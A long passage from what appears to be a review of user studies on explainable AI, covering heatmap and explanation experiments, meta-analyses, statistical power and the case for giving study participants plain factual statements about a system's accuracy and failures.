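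The standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 points without heatmaps and 4.4 points with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and 9.1 points with them. The heatmaps clearly didn't undo the loss from the biased model. They may have reduced it by about 2 points, but the confidence interval runs from 3 points of extra harm to 7 points of benefit.

Some of the heatmaps exposed the fault. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of patients over 80, whose heatmaps highlighted low bone density, which was irrelevant to the diagnosis. Adebayo and colleagues had similarly found that people may not reject a faulty model when its explanation points to the wrong thing. A clinician who sees one strange heatmap also has little reason to suspect a pattern, and may trust the output and ignore the heatmap.

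Another experiment from 2022 compared two kinds of explanation. In it, 220 American physicians, including 132 radiologists, each diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI that was right about six. Some physicians saw a box around the region that supposedly led to the AI's diagnosis. Others saw a typical X-ray of the condition the AI had named.

When the advice was right, physicians shown boxes made the correct diagnosis 92.8 percent of the time, compared with 85.3 percent for those shown typical X-rays. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6 and 26.1 percent, not a significant difference. Physicians shown boxes also spent less time on the advice and accepted it more readily, whether or not it was right, but they didn't rate it as significantly more useful.

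So the boxes may have worked mainly by persuading people to follow the advice, which helps when three quarters of it is right. No group saw the predictions alone, so the boxes may instead have done nothing while the typical X-rays did harm. Radiologists on the research team made all the explanations by hand, so a real explanation method might do worse.

An experiment with neurosurgeons measured the effect of an AI's prediction separately from the effect of its explanation. According to the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with the prediction, and then with an explanatory heatmap as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 percent with the prediction. Adding the heatmap raised it to 88.5 percent, which wasn't a significant further gain.

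Newer studies examine language models. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) assigned 101 physicians to four groups. One worked without advice, and the others received a language model's standard answer, a list of possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning. Physicians did best with the step-by-step reasoning, according to the news report *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*. The list of diagnoses, a familiar format in medicine, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. Each group had only 23 to 30 people, so the ranking needs to be replicated.

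Studies like these are a small part of the medical literature on explanations. For *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025), Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues searched for user studies published by May 2024. Of the 274 healthcare papers that passed early screening, 84 had no user study, another 39 never evaluated the explanation itself, and 18 tested people without relevant knowledge, such as lay people judging a breast cancer prediction. Eighty-two papers met the criteria.

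### Where heatmaps helped

The strongest results in favour of explanations come from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). In the first experiment, workers at a Siemens factory inspected 200 pictures of electronic products for defects, which is part of their normal job. Everyone saw the AI's quality score and a picture of a faultless product for comparison, and one group also saw a heatmap of where the defect might be. In the second, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, again with or without heatmaps.

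Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of the share of defects or lesions that people found and the share of sound products or healthy lungs that they correctly identified.

| | Factory: score only | Factory: with heatmap | Radiology: score only | Radiology: with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Followed the AI when it was right | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
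| Overruled the AI when it was wrong | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

With heatmaps, the factory workers followed more of the AI's correct outputs and overruled more of its wrong ones, so the heatmaps didn't just make them agree with the AI more often. They took no longer, about five seconds per picture. Nearly three quarters of the workers with heatmaps did better than the AI alone, which scored 95.6 percent.

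The radiologists' gain looks more like persuasion, because with heatmaps they agreed with the AI more often both when it was right and when it was wrong. They found 90.4 percent of the lesions with or without heatmaps, so the whole gain came from fewer false alarms. They correctly cleared about 77 percent of the healthy X-rays with heatmaps, up from about 68 percent without them. The AI alone cleared about 93 percent but found only 71 percent of the lesions, so a radiologist who trusted it more would raise fewer false alarms. This benefit might disappear with a worse AI.

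Heatmaps helped the factory workers a lot, but explanations did nothing for the fraud analysts. The most likely reason is that the workers could check the heatmaps. If a heatmap marks a spot on a circuit board, a worker can compare that spot with the faultless product and see at once whether a part is missing. A fraud analyst who reads that the shipping address raised the score still doesn't know whether the purchase is fraudulent. Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiments are consistent with this, since people relied less on wrong advice when checking it was much easier than solving the maze.

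The tool that worked in the matching study also showed people where they could see the answer for themselves. A heatmap on an X-ray does this only partly, because it shows where to look, but deciding whether a shadow is a lesion still takes judgement.

Explanations also had more room to improve decisions in the factory. Workers who saw only the score did 7 points worse than the AI alone, so they were rejecting good advice. But the studies differ in many other ways, and nobody has varied how easily the same professionals can check an explanation. The factory results suggest that Chen and Talwalkar's conclusion that existing explanation methods are not useful for decisions is too broad, but they don't show that a heatmap would help people detect fraud.

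### Knowing when to hand over a case

Explanations can also change how professionals see their own ability. In *Knowing (Not) to Know* (2025), people decided for each case whether to make a prediction themselves or leave it to an AI, without knowing what the AI would predict. Before they started, some saw charts of how each input generally affects the AI's predictions, but they got no explanations of the cases they had to decide.

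In the first of two experiments, 149 German estate agents estimated the asking prices of flats. An estimate counted as right if it was within 10 percent of the asking price. Agents without explanations expected to be right 54 percent of the time and were right 11 percent of the time. Those who had seen the charts expected 44 percent and achieved 14 percent, which isn't a significant improvement. They were still far too confident, but less so than the agents without explanations, and they handed 54 percent of the flats to the AI, compared with 41 percent for the other group.

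The average error of the final estimates, whether the agent or the AI made them, fell from about €335,000 to €184,000. Handing over more flats would have reduced the error even if the agents had picked them at random, because the AI's estimates were much more accurate than theirs. By a rough calculation from the averages, this accounts for about €45,000 of the improvement. The rest suggests that the agents became better at choosing which flats to hand over, although a few very expensive flats could affect these averages a lot.

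The charts were useful because they improved the results, but they didn't make the model more understandable. They didn't help the agents predict the AI's estimates, so a forward simulation test would have found no benefit.

In a second experiment, 200 people who work in finance and insurance predicted whether borrowers had repaid their loans. Explanations again reduced overconfidence, from 11.8 to 4.2 points, and the share of correct predictions rose from 63.2 to 66.0 percent. Confidence fell most on loans that people usually get wrong, but it also fell on loans they usually get right, so some people may have handed over cases they could have judged well themselves.

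The effect came mainly from people who felt that the AI reasoned differently from them. For example, a loan officer who considered it unimportant whether an applicant was a new client might learn that the AI gives this a lot of weight, and begin to doubt her own judgement of new clients. That doubt is useful only if the AI is right about them. In the estate agents' experiment, the AI was so much more accurate that even the agents who had seen the explanations would have done better by leaving every flat to it. The AI's average error was about €114,000, compared with €184,000 when these agents estimated some flats themselves and left the rest to the AI. Using the more accurate of the two for each flat would have cut the error to about €92,000.

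## Reviews and pooled results across studies

Explanations helped the estate agents but not the fraud analysts, and either result could be partly due to chance or to the particular task. A review collects many studies to reach a more reliable conclusion. Some reviews count or grade the studies, while a meta-analysis averages their results.

### How many papers test explanations on people

For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched Scopus, a large database of research papers, and found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI. Only 128 of them had tested explanations on people. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the researchers work, gives the number as 126. Either figure is 0.7 percent of the papers found, and the team had expected 30 or 40 percent.

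That figure depends heavily on the search. The researchers couldn't read all 18,254 papers, so they ran a second search for those with a word like "human" or "user" just before a word like "experiment", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview" in the title or abstract. This left 253 papers, which they checked by hand. Sixteen were off topic, and 128 of the other 237 included tests on people.

The second search left out the terms "user study", a very common name for such a test, and "participants". It missed any paper that described its test only in those words or only in the main text. Other reviewers have found far more studies. Peters and Carman, in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, analysed 220 user studies published by July 2022. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in the position paper *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*,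 analysed 607 papers with user studies.

The total of 18,254 is also questionable because it includes almost any paper that mentions "XAI" or "interpretable machine learning" in its title or abstract. Some of these papers probably apply SHAP to a new dataset and make no claim about what readers will understand. The share of papers with user studies is higher in narrower collections. Moshkovitz and colleagues found user studies in 11 percent of recent conference papers, and an earlier survey that Suh and colleagues cite found them in a fifth of 300 papers.

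The 0.7 percent is therefore best read as a minimum. But Suh and colleagues point out that even if they missed nine out of ten tests, the share would be only 7 percent. The larger count supports their point, since 607 papers would be about 3 percent of 18,254.

### How good the tests are

Many of these tests are weak. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues counted, 13 didn't report how many people took part, and some others had only two or three experts as participants. In many papers, people were only asked whether they found a method explainable, or to compare its explanation with an obviously worse one.

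Pičulin and colleagues report that most of the 607 papers they reviewed lack reproducibility, a discussion of limitations, a comparison with a baseline, or placebo explanations. Most of the studies also bear little resemblance to real use. The missing baselines are especially serious because, without a condition in which users see only the model's prediction, gains from the prediction can look like gains from the explanation.

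Peters and Carman found that 88 percent of the 220 studies they reviewed gave no reason for their number of participants. The same share of the purely quantitative studies reported no power analysis, a calculation of how many people a study needs to detect an effect of a given size. Studies that justified their number of participants tended to have more of them.

In the same review, 68 percent of the papers drew conclusions about people or users in general. An example is "explanations lead people to view errors as being 'less incorrect'". The test was strict, since one such sentence was enough for a paper to be counted. Writing "led participants" instead would have been acceptable, so the 68 percent is partly a measure of writing style.

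They also found that 107 of 152 studies meant to test lay people showed no sign that the researchers had asked about participants' technical background, which can change how people respond to explanations. Peters and Carman report in *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* that most studies sampled only Western populations. Psychologists have found that people in different cultures tend to explain things differently, so a method that works best for American online workers may not work best elsewhere.

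### How researchers combine results

Studies measure performance on different scales, so a meta-analysis first converts each result into an effect size, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the spread (standard deviation) of individual scores. In the earlier example, adding an attribution to the model's output raised credit officers' accuracy from 70 to 72 percent. If the officers' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the effect size is 2 / 10 = 0.2. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

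The researchers then average the effect sizes, giving more weight to the more precise studies. Most use a random-effects model, which assumes that the true effect differs from study to study and estimates the average of those effects. That assumption is reasonable here because a heatmap might help people inspect circuit boards but not judge film reviews.

Researchers call the variation in true effects heterogeneity, and often measure it with I², the percentage of the variation in results that goes beyond what chance would produce. If I² is 0, the studies differ no more than repeated runs of one experiment would. If it is 90 percent, most of the variation comes from real differences between the studies, such as their tasks and participants.

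*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to pool results, using nine articles. Adding an explanation to the model's output had an average effect of 0.07 (95 percent confidence interval −0.15 to 0.30).

The prediction interval, which estimates where the true effect in a new study would probably fall, ran from −0.59 to 0.74. So although the average effect was close to zero, explanations could help a lot in one setting and do serious harm in another.

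### What explanations add to a model's output

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 27 articles, three times as many as were available four years earlier. All reported experiments in which separate groups of people made decisions that were either right or wrong. The comparison between showing explanations and showing the model's output alone covers 7,706 people.

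| What Haag compared | Effect size | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Output and explanation, against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Output and explanation, against output alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| – feature attributions only | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| – example-based explanations only | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| – counterfactual explanations only | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |
| – studies at low risk of bias only | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
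| – studies at high risk of bias only | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

People do much better with a model's output and an explanation than on their own, but most of that gain seems to come from the output. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a standardized effect of 0.09 is a difference of 0.9 points.

The second comparison had an I² of 50 percent. When Haag removed the five most unusual of its 68 results, I² fell to 15 percent and the average hardly changed. Haag concludes that a few studies cause most of the disagreement. This may be right, but removing the most extreme results usually makes the rest look more alike.

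Haag graded each study's risk of bias with a standard checklist from medical research, which covers, for example, whether the researchers assigned people to groups at random and whether they removed participants afterwards. The average effect was 0.05 in studies at low risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.28 in those at high risk. These differences were statistically significant. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect was 0.07 (−0.01 to 0.15) and no longer significant.

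Only four of the 33 studies were at high risk, so this pattern could partly reflect what those four tested. In the comparison with no help, the studies at low risk reported larger gains than those with some concerns, although the difference wasn't significant. Still, the better studies give little reason to expect much benefit from adding an explanation.

The type of explanation made no significant difference (p = 0.49). But Haag's types are broad. Rules called anchors count as counterfactuals, and LIME, SHAP and heatmaps all count as feature attributions, so the analysis can't show whether LIME is better than SHAP. The studies of each type also used different tasks, and a type may look better because researchers tested it on tasks where explanations could help more.

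Haag suggests that an explanation's effect depends on how well it fits the task. In Bin Rawshan and colleagues' experiment, for example, the decision tree helped people more with mushrooms, while the weights helped them more with wines. The meta-analysis didn't measure fit, so it can't confirm this.

The average also leaves out much of the evidence described earlier. Haag excluded prediction tests, estimation tasks such as pricing houses, and experiments in which the same people worked both with and without explanations. The fraud analysts worked under both conditions, so their results could not have been included.

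### Two larger analyses that seem to disagree

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with an AI did better than people alone, with an effect of 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74). But they did worse than the better of the two alone, with an effect of −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07).

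Explanations did not significantly change either result. The gain over people working alone was 0.62 (0.51 to 0.73) with explanations and 0.65 (0.52 to 0.78) without. The researchers suggested that the field focus less on explanations and more on other questions, such as how to divide tasks between people and AI.

In October 2026, the same researchers published an analysis in *AutoAnalysis* that seems to contradict this (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). They used AI agents to find and read the papers and extract the figures, collecting 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, all on generative AI, such as chatbots. People with an AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61), but this time the gain was larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

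Both analyses could be right, partly because they cover different systems. The earlier one included mostly older kinds of AI, while the new one excluded simple predictive models. A generative AI's explanation is often a written argument for its answer, as in Kim, Vaughan and colleagues' chatbot experiment, and it may contain facts the reader didn't know, which a list of influential inputs usually doesn't.

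The new result also doesn't isolate the effect of the explanations. For example, accuracy might rise from 60 to 75 percent in a study that gives people an AI with explanations, and from 70 to 75 percent in another study with an easier task and an AI without explanations. The first gain would be three times as large even if nobody read the explanations. *AutoAnalysis* found that people gained more when the AI was better at the task than they were. If the studies with explanations used such tasks more often, that alone could produce the pattern. The 2024 analysis has the same weakness because it compared studies with explanations to studies without them. Haag's comparison is better for this question because each experiment had its own prediction-only condition.

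Even if the explanations caused the larger gains, they may have done so only by persuading people to follow the AI more often. This would not necessarily help people do better than the AI alone, and *AutoAnalysis* reports the benefit of explanations only for the comparison with people alone.

Chance may also play a role. The researchers tested many study characteristics without correcting for the number of comparisons, so they treat the explanation result as exploratory. The 2024 result is also too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit. By a rough calculation from its intervals, explanations could have reduced the gain by as much as 0.20 or increased it by as much as 0.14.

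In both analyses, smaller experiments also tended to have larger reported gains over people working alone. This can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

### Experiments in which people can learn

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-analyzed the 74 papers from 2024. Their results suggest that explanations may need time to work. The typical study had one session, about 30 cases and no practice, and only 10 of the papers included conditions in which people were told the right answer after each case.

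Feedback could make explanations more useful by helping users learn, rather than guess, which reasons to distrust. For example, a credit officer who learns which loans defaulted might notice that the model is often wrong when the explanation lists a recent change of address as the main reason.

Berger and colleagues compared people using an AI with either the person or the AI alone, whichever did better. In studies with explanations, the effect was 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) with feedback and −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) without it. In studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

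However, only 24 effect sizes came from conditions with both explanations and feedback, and the interval for these includes zero. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so the ones that provided it may have differed in other ways. The result doesn't yet show that feedback makes explanations work, but it is a good reason to test this in an experiment.

Many real jobs also provide little feedback. A lender may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, and never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

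### How many people it takes to rank two methods

The small effects in these analyses also help to explain why individual experiments so rarely agree on the best method. Researchers usually accept a 5 percent risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist, and want an 80 percent chance of finding one that does. For two separate groups, the number of people needed in each is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

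where d is the effect size. The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent risk, with a test that looks for differences in either direction, and the 0.84 comes from the 80 percent chance.

| Effect size | People per group | People in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | 126 |
| 0.2 | 392 | 784 |
| 0.1 | 1,568 | 3,136 |

Halving the effect size quadruples the number of people a study needs. To detect the credit officers' improvement from 70 to 72 percent, a researcher would need nearly 800 officers.

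Most experiments are much smaller. Lai and Tan had 80 people per group, and Bansal and colleagues had about 100. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) had 80 people in its prediction-only group. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) re-analyses several earlier experiments, with 1,423 people across 16 kinds of explanation, or about 89 for each.

An experiment with 89 people per group has only about a one in four chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. The difference between the groups must reach about 0.29 to be statistically significant, so if the true effect is 0.2, every significant result in the right direction will exaggerate it by almost half or more. A method's advantage in one small experiment may therefore be due to chance, and it may well shrink or disappear when researchers repeat the comparison.

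Ranking two methods is often harder than showing that one helps, because the difference between them can be smaller than the gain from either. In Haag's analysis, feature attributions had an average effect of 0.11 and example-based explanations 0.07. If the true difference were 0.04, an experiment would need 9,800 people per group to detect it.

Comparing more methods requires even more participants. Colin and colleagues tested six ways of making heatmaps, which gives 15 pairs to compare. With the simplest correction for that many comparisons, detecting a difference of 0.2 between any given pair would take about 710 people per method, or almost 4,300 in total, compared with the roughly 240 they had in each scenario.

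Researchers can reduce these numbers by having each person use both methods, so that differences in ability between people matter less. If people's scores with the two methods correlate at 0.5, detecting an effect of 0.2 takes 196 people instead of 784 split between two groups. But practice with one method can affect results with the other. Having half the participants start with each method helps balance this, but can't remove the problem if, say, people learn more from using SHAP first than from using LIME first.

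These calculations apply to small differences. An experiment with 63 people per group is large enough to detect an effect of 0.5, and the gains in the Siemens factory show that explanations can make a large difference.

### "No difference found" and "shown to be equal"

A small experiment will often find no significant difference between two methods even when one is clearly better, yet people often take such a result to mean that the methods are equally good. Schemmer and colleagues found no significant benefit from adding explanations, but their interval included effects as large as 0.30.

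To show that two methods are practically equal, researchers must first decide how large a difference would matter. They then check whether the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. *Beyond AI advice* used a similar approach, with a margin of 1 percent, to compare explained AI advice with a method that combines independent human and AI judgements. The combined judgements were more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons.

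If only effects of at least 0.2 matter, Haag's interval of 0.01 to 0.16 means that explanations add practically nothing on average, even though the effect is statistically significant. A hospital might choose a smaller margin, since even one more correct diagnosis in a hundred could be worth having, and the same interval would then leave open whether explanations help enough to matter.

The results for different types of explanation are much less conclusive. By a rough calculation from the intervals, feature attributions could be anywhere from 0.38 better than counterfactuals to 0.12 worse. Haag found no significant difference between the types, but didn't show that they are equal.

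Showing that two methods are nearly equal takes roughly as many people as finding a small difference between them. If two methods are equally good, an experiment needs about 430 people per group for an 80 percent chance of showing that they differ by less than 0.2 standard deviations. Jalali and colleagues found similar scores for LIME and SHAP in their first round, which had 46 participants in total.

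## Why a study may state facts about a system instead of using an explanation method

If ranking two explanation methods takes hundreds or thousands of people, a researcher who is using a model to study something else can't first find out which method is best. She might want to know whether credit officers overrule a lender's model more often when they are accountable for wrong refusals, or whom applicants blame for such refusals. Her participants must still know something about the model. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, point out that overseers can't intervene unless they understand enough to recognise when they should. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) uses the term "epistemic access" for an overseer's ability to get and process the information needed for this.

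The researcher could add SHAP figures or heatmaps, but she would have little evidence for choosing one over the other. Of the 43 people who answered a survey in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026), 20 said they chose a method partly because it was popular. Techniques for describing a network's internals don't solve the problem either, since *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists making a model's mechanisms understandable to non-experts as an open question.

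A study can instead use a plain system statement, a short text in a fixed form that covers what the system predicts, what data it uses, how often it is right and where it fails. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) argue in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that anyone considering an explanation method should first show that simpler tools aren't enough. They were writing about practical tasks like finding bugs, but the same principle makes sense for background information in an experiment.

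### The case for plain facts

An explanation method can itself change how people respond to a system. In *The Response Shift Paradigm to Quantify Human Trust in AI Recommendations* (2022), people changed their answers more when an AI's advice came with explanations, and the explanations didn't necessarily have to be good. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) reports two experiments with AI systems that answer questions about pictures. The researchers removed the colour from some pictures to limit what the systems could do. People who read the systems' explanations rated these limited abilities higher than people who read none did.

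If every group in an experiment sees the same explanations, their effect cancels out when the researcher compares the groups only if it is the same for every group. Suppose officers with plain facts overrule 30 percent of wrong refusals when they aren't accountable and 50 percent when they are. With explanations, accountable officers might feel that reading them was enough checking and overrule only 35 percent, while the others still overrule 30 percent. The researcher would conclude that accountability hardly matters, although the explanations had suppressed its effect.

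A large experiment from 2024 shows how hard it is to rule out afterwards that an explanation method affected the results. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. Some had no AI, some had an AI that favoured men and Germans, and some had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. Both AIs came with LIME-based grades for each characteristic, such as two plus signs for being male. The professionals followed the biased AI as readily as the fair one, but this finding may hold only for people who see such grades, because everyone who had an AI also saw them. Two plus signs next to "male" might have alerted some professionals to the bias and looked like a sound reason to others.

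The effect also depends on the method and the task, so a researcher can't measure it once and subtract it from later results. In a pilot study in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), people followed 62.0 percent of an AI's wrong recommendations without explanations, 62.5 percent with feature attributions, and 70.9 percent when the explanation was a predicted outcome. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) links explanations that contain examples to more reliance on wrong advice. The task matters too, since heatmaps helped people predict the outputs of a classifier of huskies and wolves but not those of a classifier of foxes.

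In studies of fairness, the explanation method can shift the opinion researchers are measuring. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review, describes an experiment that compared several styles of explanation. People judged an algorithm less fair when the explanation showed similar cases than when it showed how the inputs would have to change to get a different result.

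The explanation may also be wrong about the model, and different methods often give different reasons for the same output. Baer and colleagues' participants hardly beat chance when their heatmaps were badly wrong, and in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, uninformative heatmaps were worse than none. Such errors would be especially troublesome in a study of responsibility. If an officer lets a wrong refusal stand because the explanation wrongly attributed it to late payments, participants may excuse her, and the researcher may not know that the explanation was false. A plain statement about the system can be false too, but anyone with the lender's records can check it by counting. It can also go out of date if the model's performance gets worse.

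Every participant can read the same written description, whereas SHAP produces different figures for each applicant, and people have to learn to read them. In *Why not both?* (2023), only the group with explanations went through an introduction to the charts, and the researchers paid its members $3.20 instead of $3.00 for the extra work, so that group differed from the others in its training as well as in what it saw with each case. A researcher can also change one detail of a written description and keep the rest the same. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) gives this as one reason for running experiments on written scenarios.

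Other researchers can reuse the text that states facts about a system if they can find it. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) reviewed tests of explanations on people and noted that many studies didn't report details of the instructions they gave participants. Without those details, readers may not be able to tell whether participants knew that the AI was often wrong, and so whether they trusted it too much.

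Reporting doesn't seem to have improved much since. Collins (2025), in *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, estimates that fewer than 10 percent of the papers he has read have openly available data, and complains that the papers don't describe their models and software in enough detail for others to rebuild them. This is one reader's estimate, though he has read hundreds of these papers. A plain system statement is short enough to print in any paper and can be used without rebuilding software, although it doesn't make researchers publish their materials.

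### A statement for the loan model

Suppose the lender tries its model on 1,000 past applicants who all received loans, so that it knows which of them later missed payments.

| | Later missed payments | Did not miss payments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model would have refused | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Model would have accepted | 100 | 700 | 800 |
| All applicants | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

A researcher could give participants the following statement:

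> This system estimates whether loan applicants will miss payments, and recommends refusing those with a high risk. It uses their income, their debts and their record of late payments. It has no information about why a payment was late. The lender tested it on 1,000 past applicants who had all received loans. The system would have refused 200 of them, of whom 120 later missed payments and 80 did not. It would have accepted the other 800, of whom 100 later missed payments and 700 did not.

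She could replace the last two sentences with "The system is 82 percent accurate." This is true, because the system was right about 120 + 700 = 820 people out of 1,000. But 80 of the 200 refusals were wrong, or 40 percent, and someone who read only the new sentence might expect about 18 percent, or 36. The figure of 82 percent also sounds more impressive than it is, since a lender that accepted everyone would be right about 780 people, or 78 percent.

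Two systems with the same accuracy can also make very different mistakes. A system that refused only 40 people, all of whom later missed payments, would be right about 40 + 780 = 820 people, which is also 82 percent. An officer reviewing its refusals would have none to correct, compared with 80 for the lender's system. In a study of whether officers trust refusals too much, "82 percent accurate" would leave out how many refusals are wrong, which is the number officers need most.

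Even with the full statement, an officer can't tell which refusals to overturn. Each refusal is still more likely to be right than wrong, so if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, an officer with no other information should overturn none of them. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, recommend short descriptions that cover only common or serious failures and help people decide when and how to override an AI.

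For the loan model, such a description might be "Of the 200 people the system refused, 60 had less than two years of credit history, and the system was wrong about 45 of those 60." An officer who accepted these 60 people and otherwise followed the system would correct 45 mistakes and make 15 new ones, so she would be right about 850 people instead of 820.

### Similar wording in published experiments

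Several researchers have described an AI to participants in fixed sentences. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) is the closest match to the design proposed here. To isolate the effect of the source, the researchers gave everyone identical advice and said its source was 80 percent accurate, but told some people the source was a human and others that it was an AI. If they hadn't stated the accuracy, some participants might have followed the AI more because they assumed it was more accurate.

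In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020) studied fairness by having 579 online workers read about an invented algorithm that awarded a sought-after qualification. The researchers assembled each description from fixed sentences, such as "The algorithm was outsourced to a company that specializes in applicant assessment software", and added a table of error rates by gender, age and race. Workers had to pass a quiz on the description before continuing. The paper prints the sentences, so other researchers can reuse them.

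In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), a study of lie detection, some participants read that the AI had picked out the right person in one set out of five, making it 20 percent accurate. The researchers called the system "the AI" to avoid influencing people's trust, and *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) introduced its AI in a neutral tone for a similar reason. A notice in *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (2024) gave the AI's accuracy on three kinds of statements about a confidentiality agreement: 93 percent for those that agreed with the document, 90 percent for those on matters the document didn't discuss, and 75 percent for those that contradicted it.

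Cabrera and colleagues come closest to giving a reason for stating facts about a system instead of using an explanation method. They note that post-hoc explanations have had small or even harmful effects on decisions, and propose describing what a model tends to do instead of why it does it. They told people that an AI was 90 percent accurate, and told some of them how accurate it was on two kinds of cases where it did worse. But they tested these descriptions as a way to improve decisions, not as background, and they also suggest combining them with explanations.

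These researchers say they state facts about a system to isolate one factor, avoid skewing trust or improve decisions. They do not cite the lack of a proven best explanation method as a reason. The case for plain system statements therefore combines separate findings and does not reflect an established practice. None of these experiments tests whether such statements lead to more consistent results than explanations do.

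### When the objections are decisive

A study of explanations can't replace them with plain facts about the system. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) compared how much people blamed an AI, its developer and its user under different explainability conditions. It could not have made that comparison if participants had read only those facts. Such a study can still give everyone the facts as background and show explanations to only some participants.

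The statement also doesn't explain why the model refused a particular applicant, so it is not enough if participants have to judge or contest a single decision. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) cites evidence that people consider decisions fairer when they get clear individual reasons, whether a person or a machine made the decision. A study that gave applicants only overall figures could therefore make a lender seem less fair than it would seem in practice. One solution is to invent a model with a rule so simple that the researcher can state the true reason for every refusal, such as "more than three late payments", without an explanation method.

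The reasons for individual outputs matter less when participants judge the system as a whole, for example whether a bank should use it. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which means correcting single outputs, from systemic oversight, which means monitoring results over many cases. Overall figures suit a study of systemic oversight, but participants in a study of real-time oversight also need the applicants' files, and perhaps the reasons for each output.

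Real products may show explanations too, such as Gaube and colleagues' example of a hospital tool that highlights suspicious regions of a brain scan. A study that left out the highlighting could over- or underestimate how many of the tool's mistakes radiologists catch. So a researcher who wants to predict how people will use a particular product should show participants what its users see. But if she wants to know whether accountability makes people more careful in general, using one product's explanations could make the answer depend on that product. With enough participants, she can run the experiment both with and without explanations.

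Plain facts about a system also influence people. Wang and colleagues' participants rated the algorithm about 0.4 points less fair on a seven-point scale when the table showed unequal error rates. The size of the effect depended on what else the description said. In one version, unequal error rates lowered the rating by about 1.1 points if an outside company had built the algorithm, but by only about 0.1 if the organisation's own computer scientists had. For this reason, some researchers withhold such facts. In *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?* (2025), participants got no information about the AI's accuracy, so that any differences in how much they relied on it would come mainly from the displays being compared.

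Leaving out facts about a system can also bias a study, because participants guess what they aren't told. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, found that calling a country "a democracy" changes people's beliefs about where it is. Similarly, people who read about a bank's loan model might assume that it is more accurate than a charity's. A researcher can prevent this by giving the same error figures for both. Dafoe and colleagues also found that stating a detail fixes people's beliefs only about that detail and closely related ones, so participants might still assume that the charity's model is more lenient.

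A plain statement about a system can still affect participants, but the researcher knows exactly what it contains and can change one fact at a time. For example, she could tell half of the officers in her study that 45 of the 60 refusals of people with a short credit history were wrong, and tell the other half that 15 were. If accountability makes officers check more files in both halves, the finding doesn't depend on which figure they were given. She can't use this method to measure what people believe about a system before anyone informs them, because any figure she gave them could change that belief.

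## How well people understand plain statements about a system

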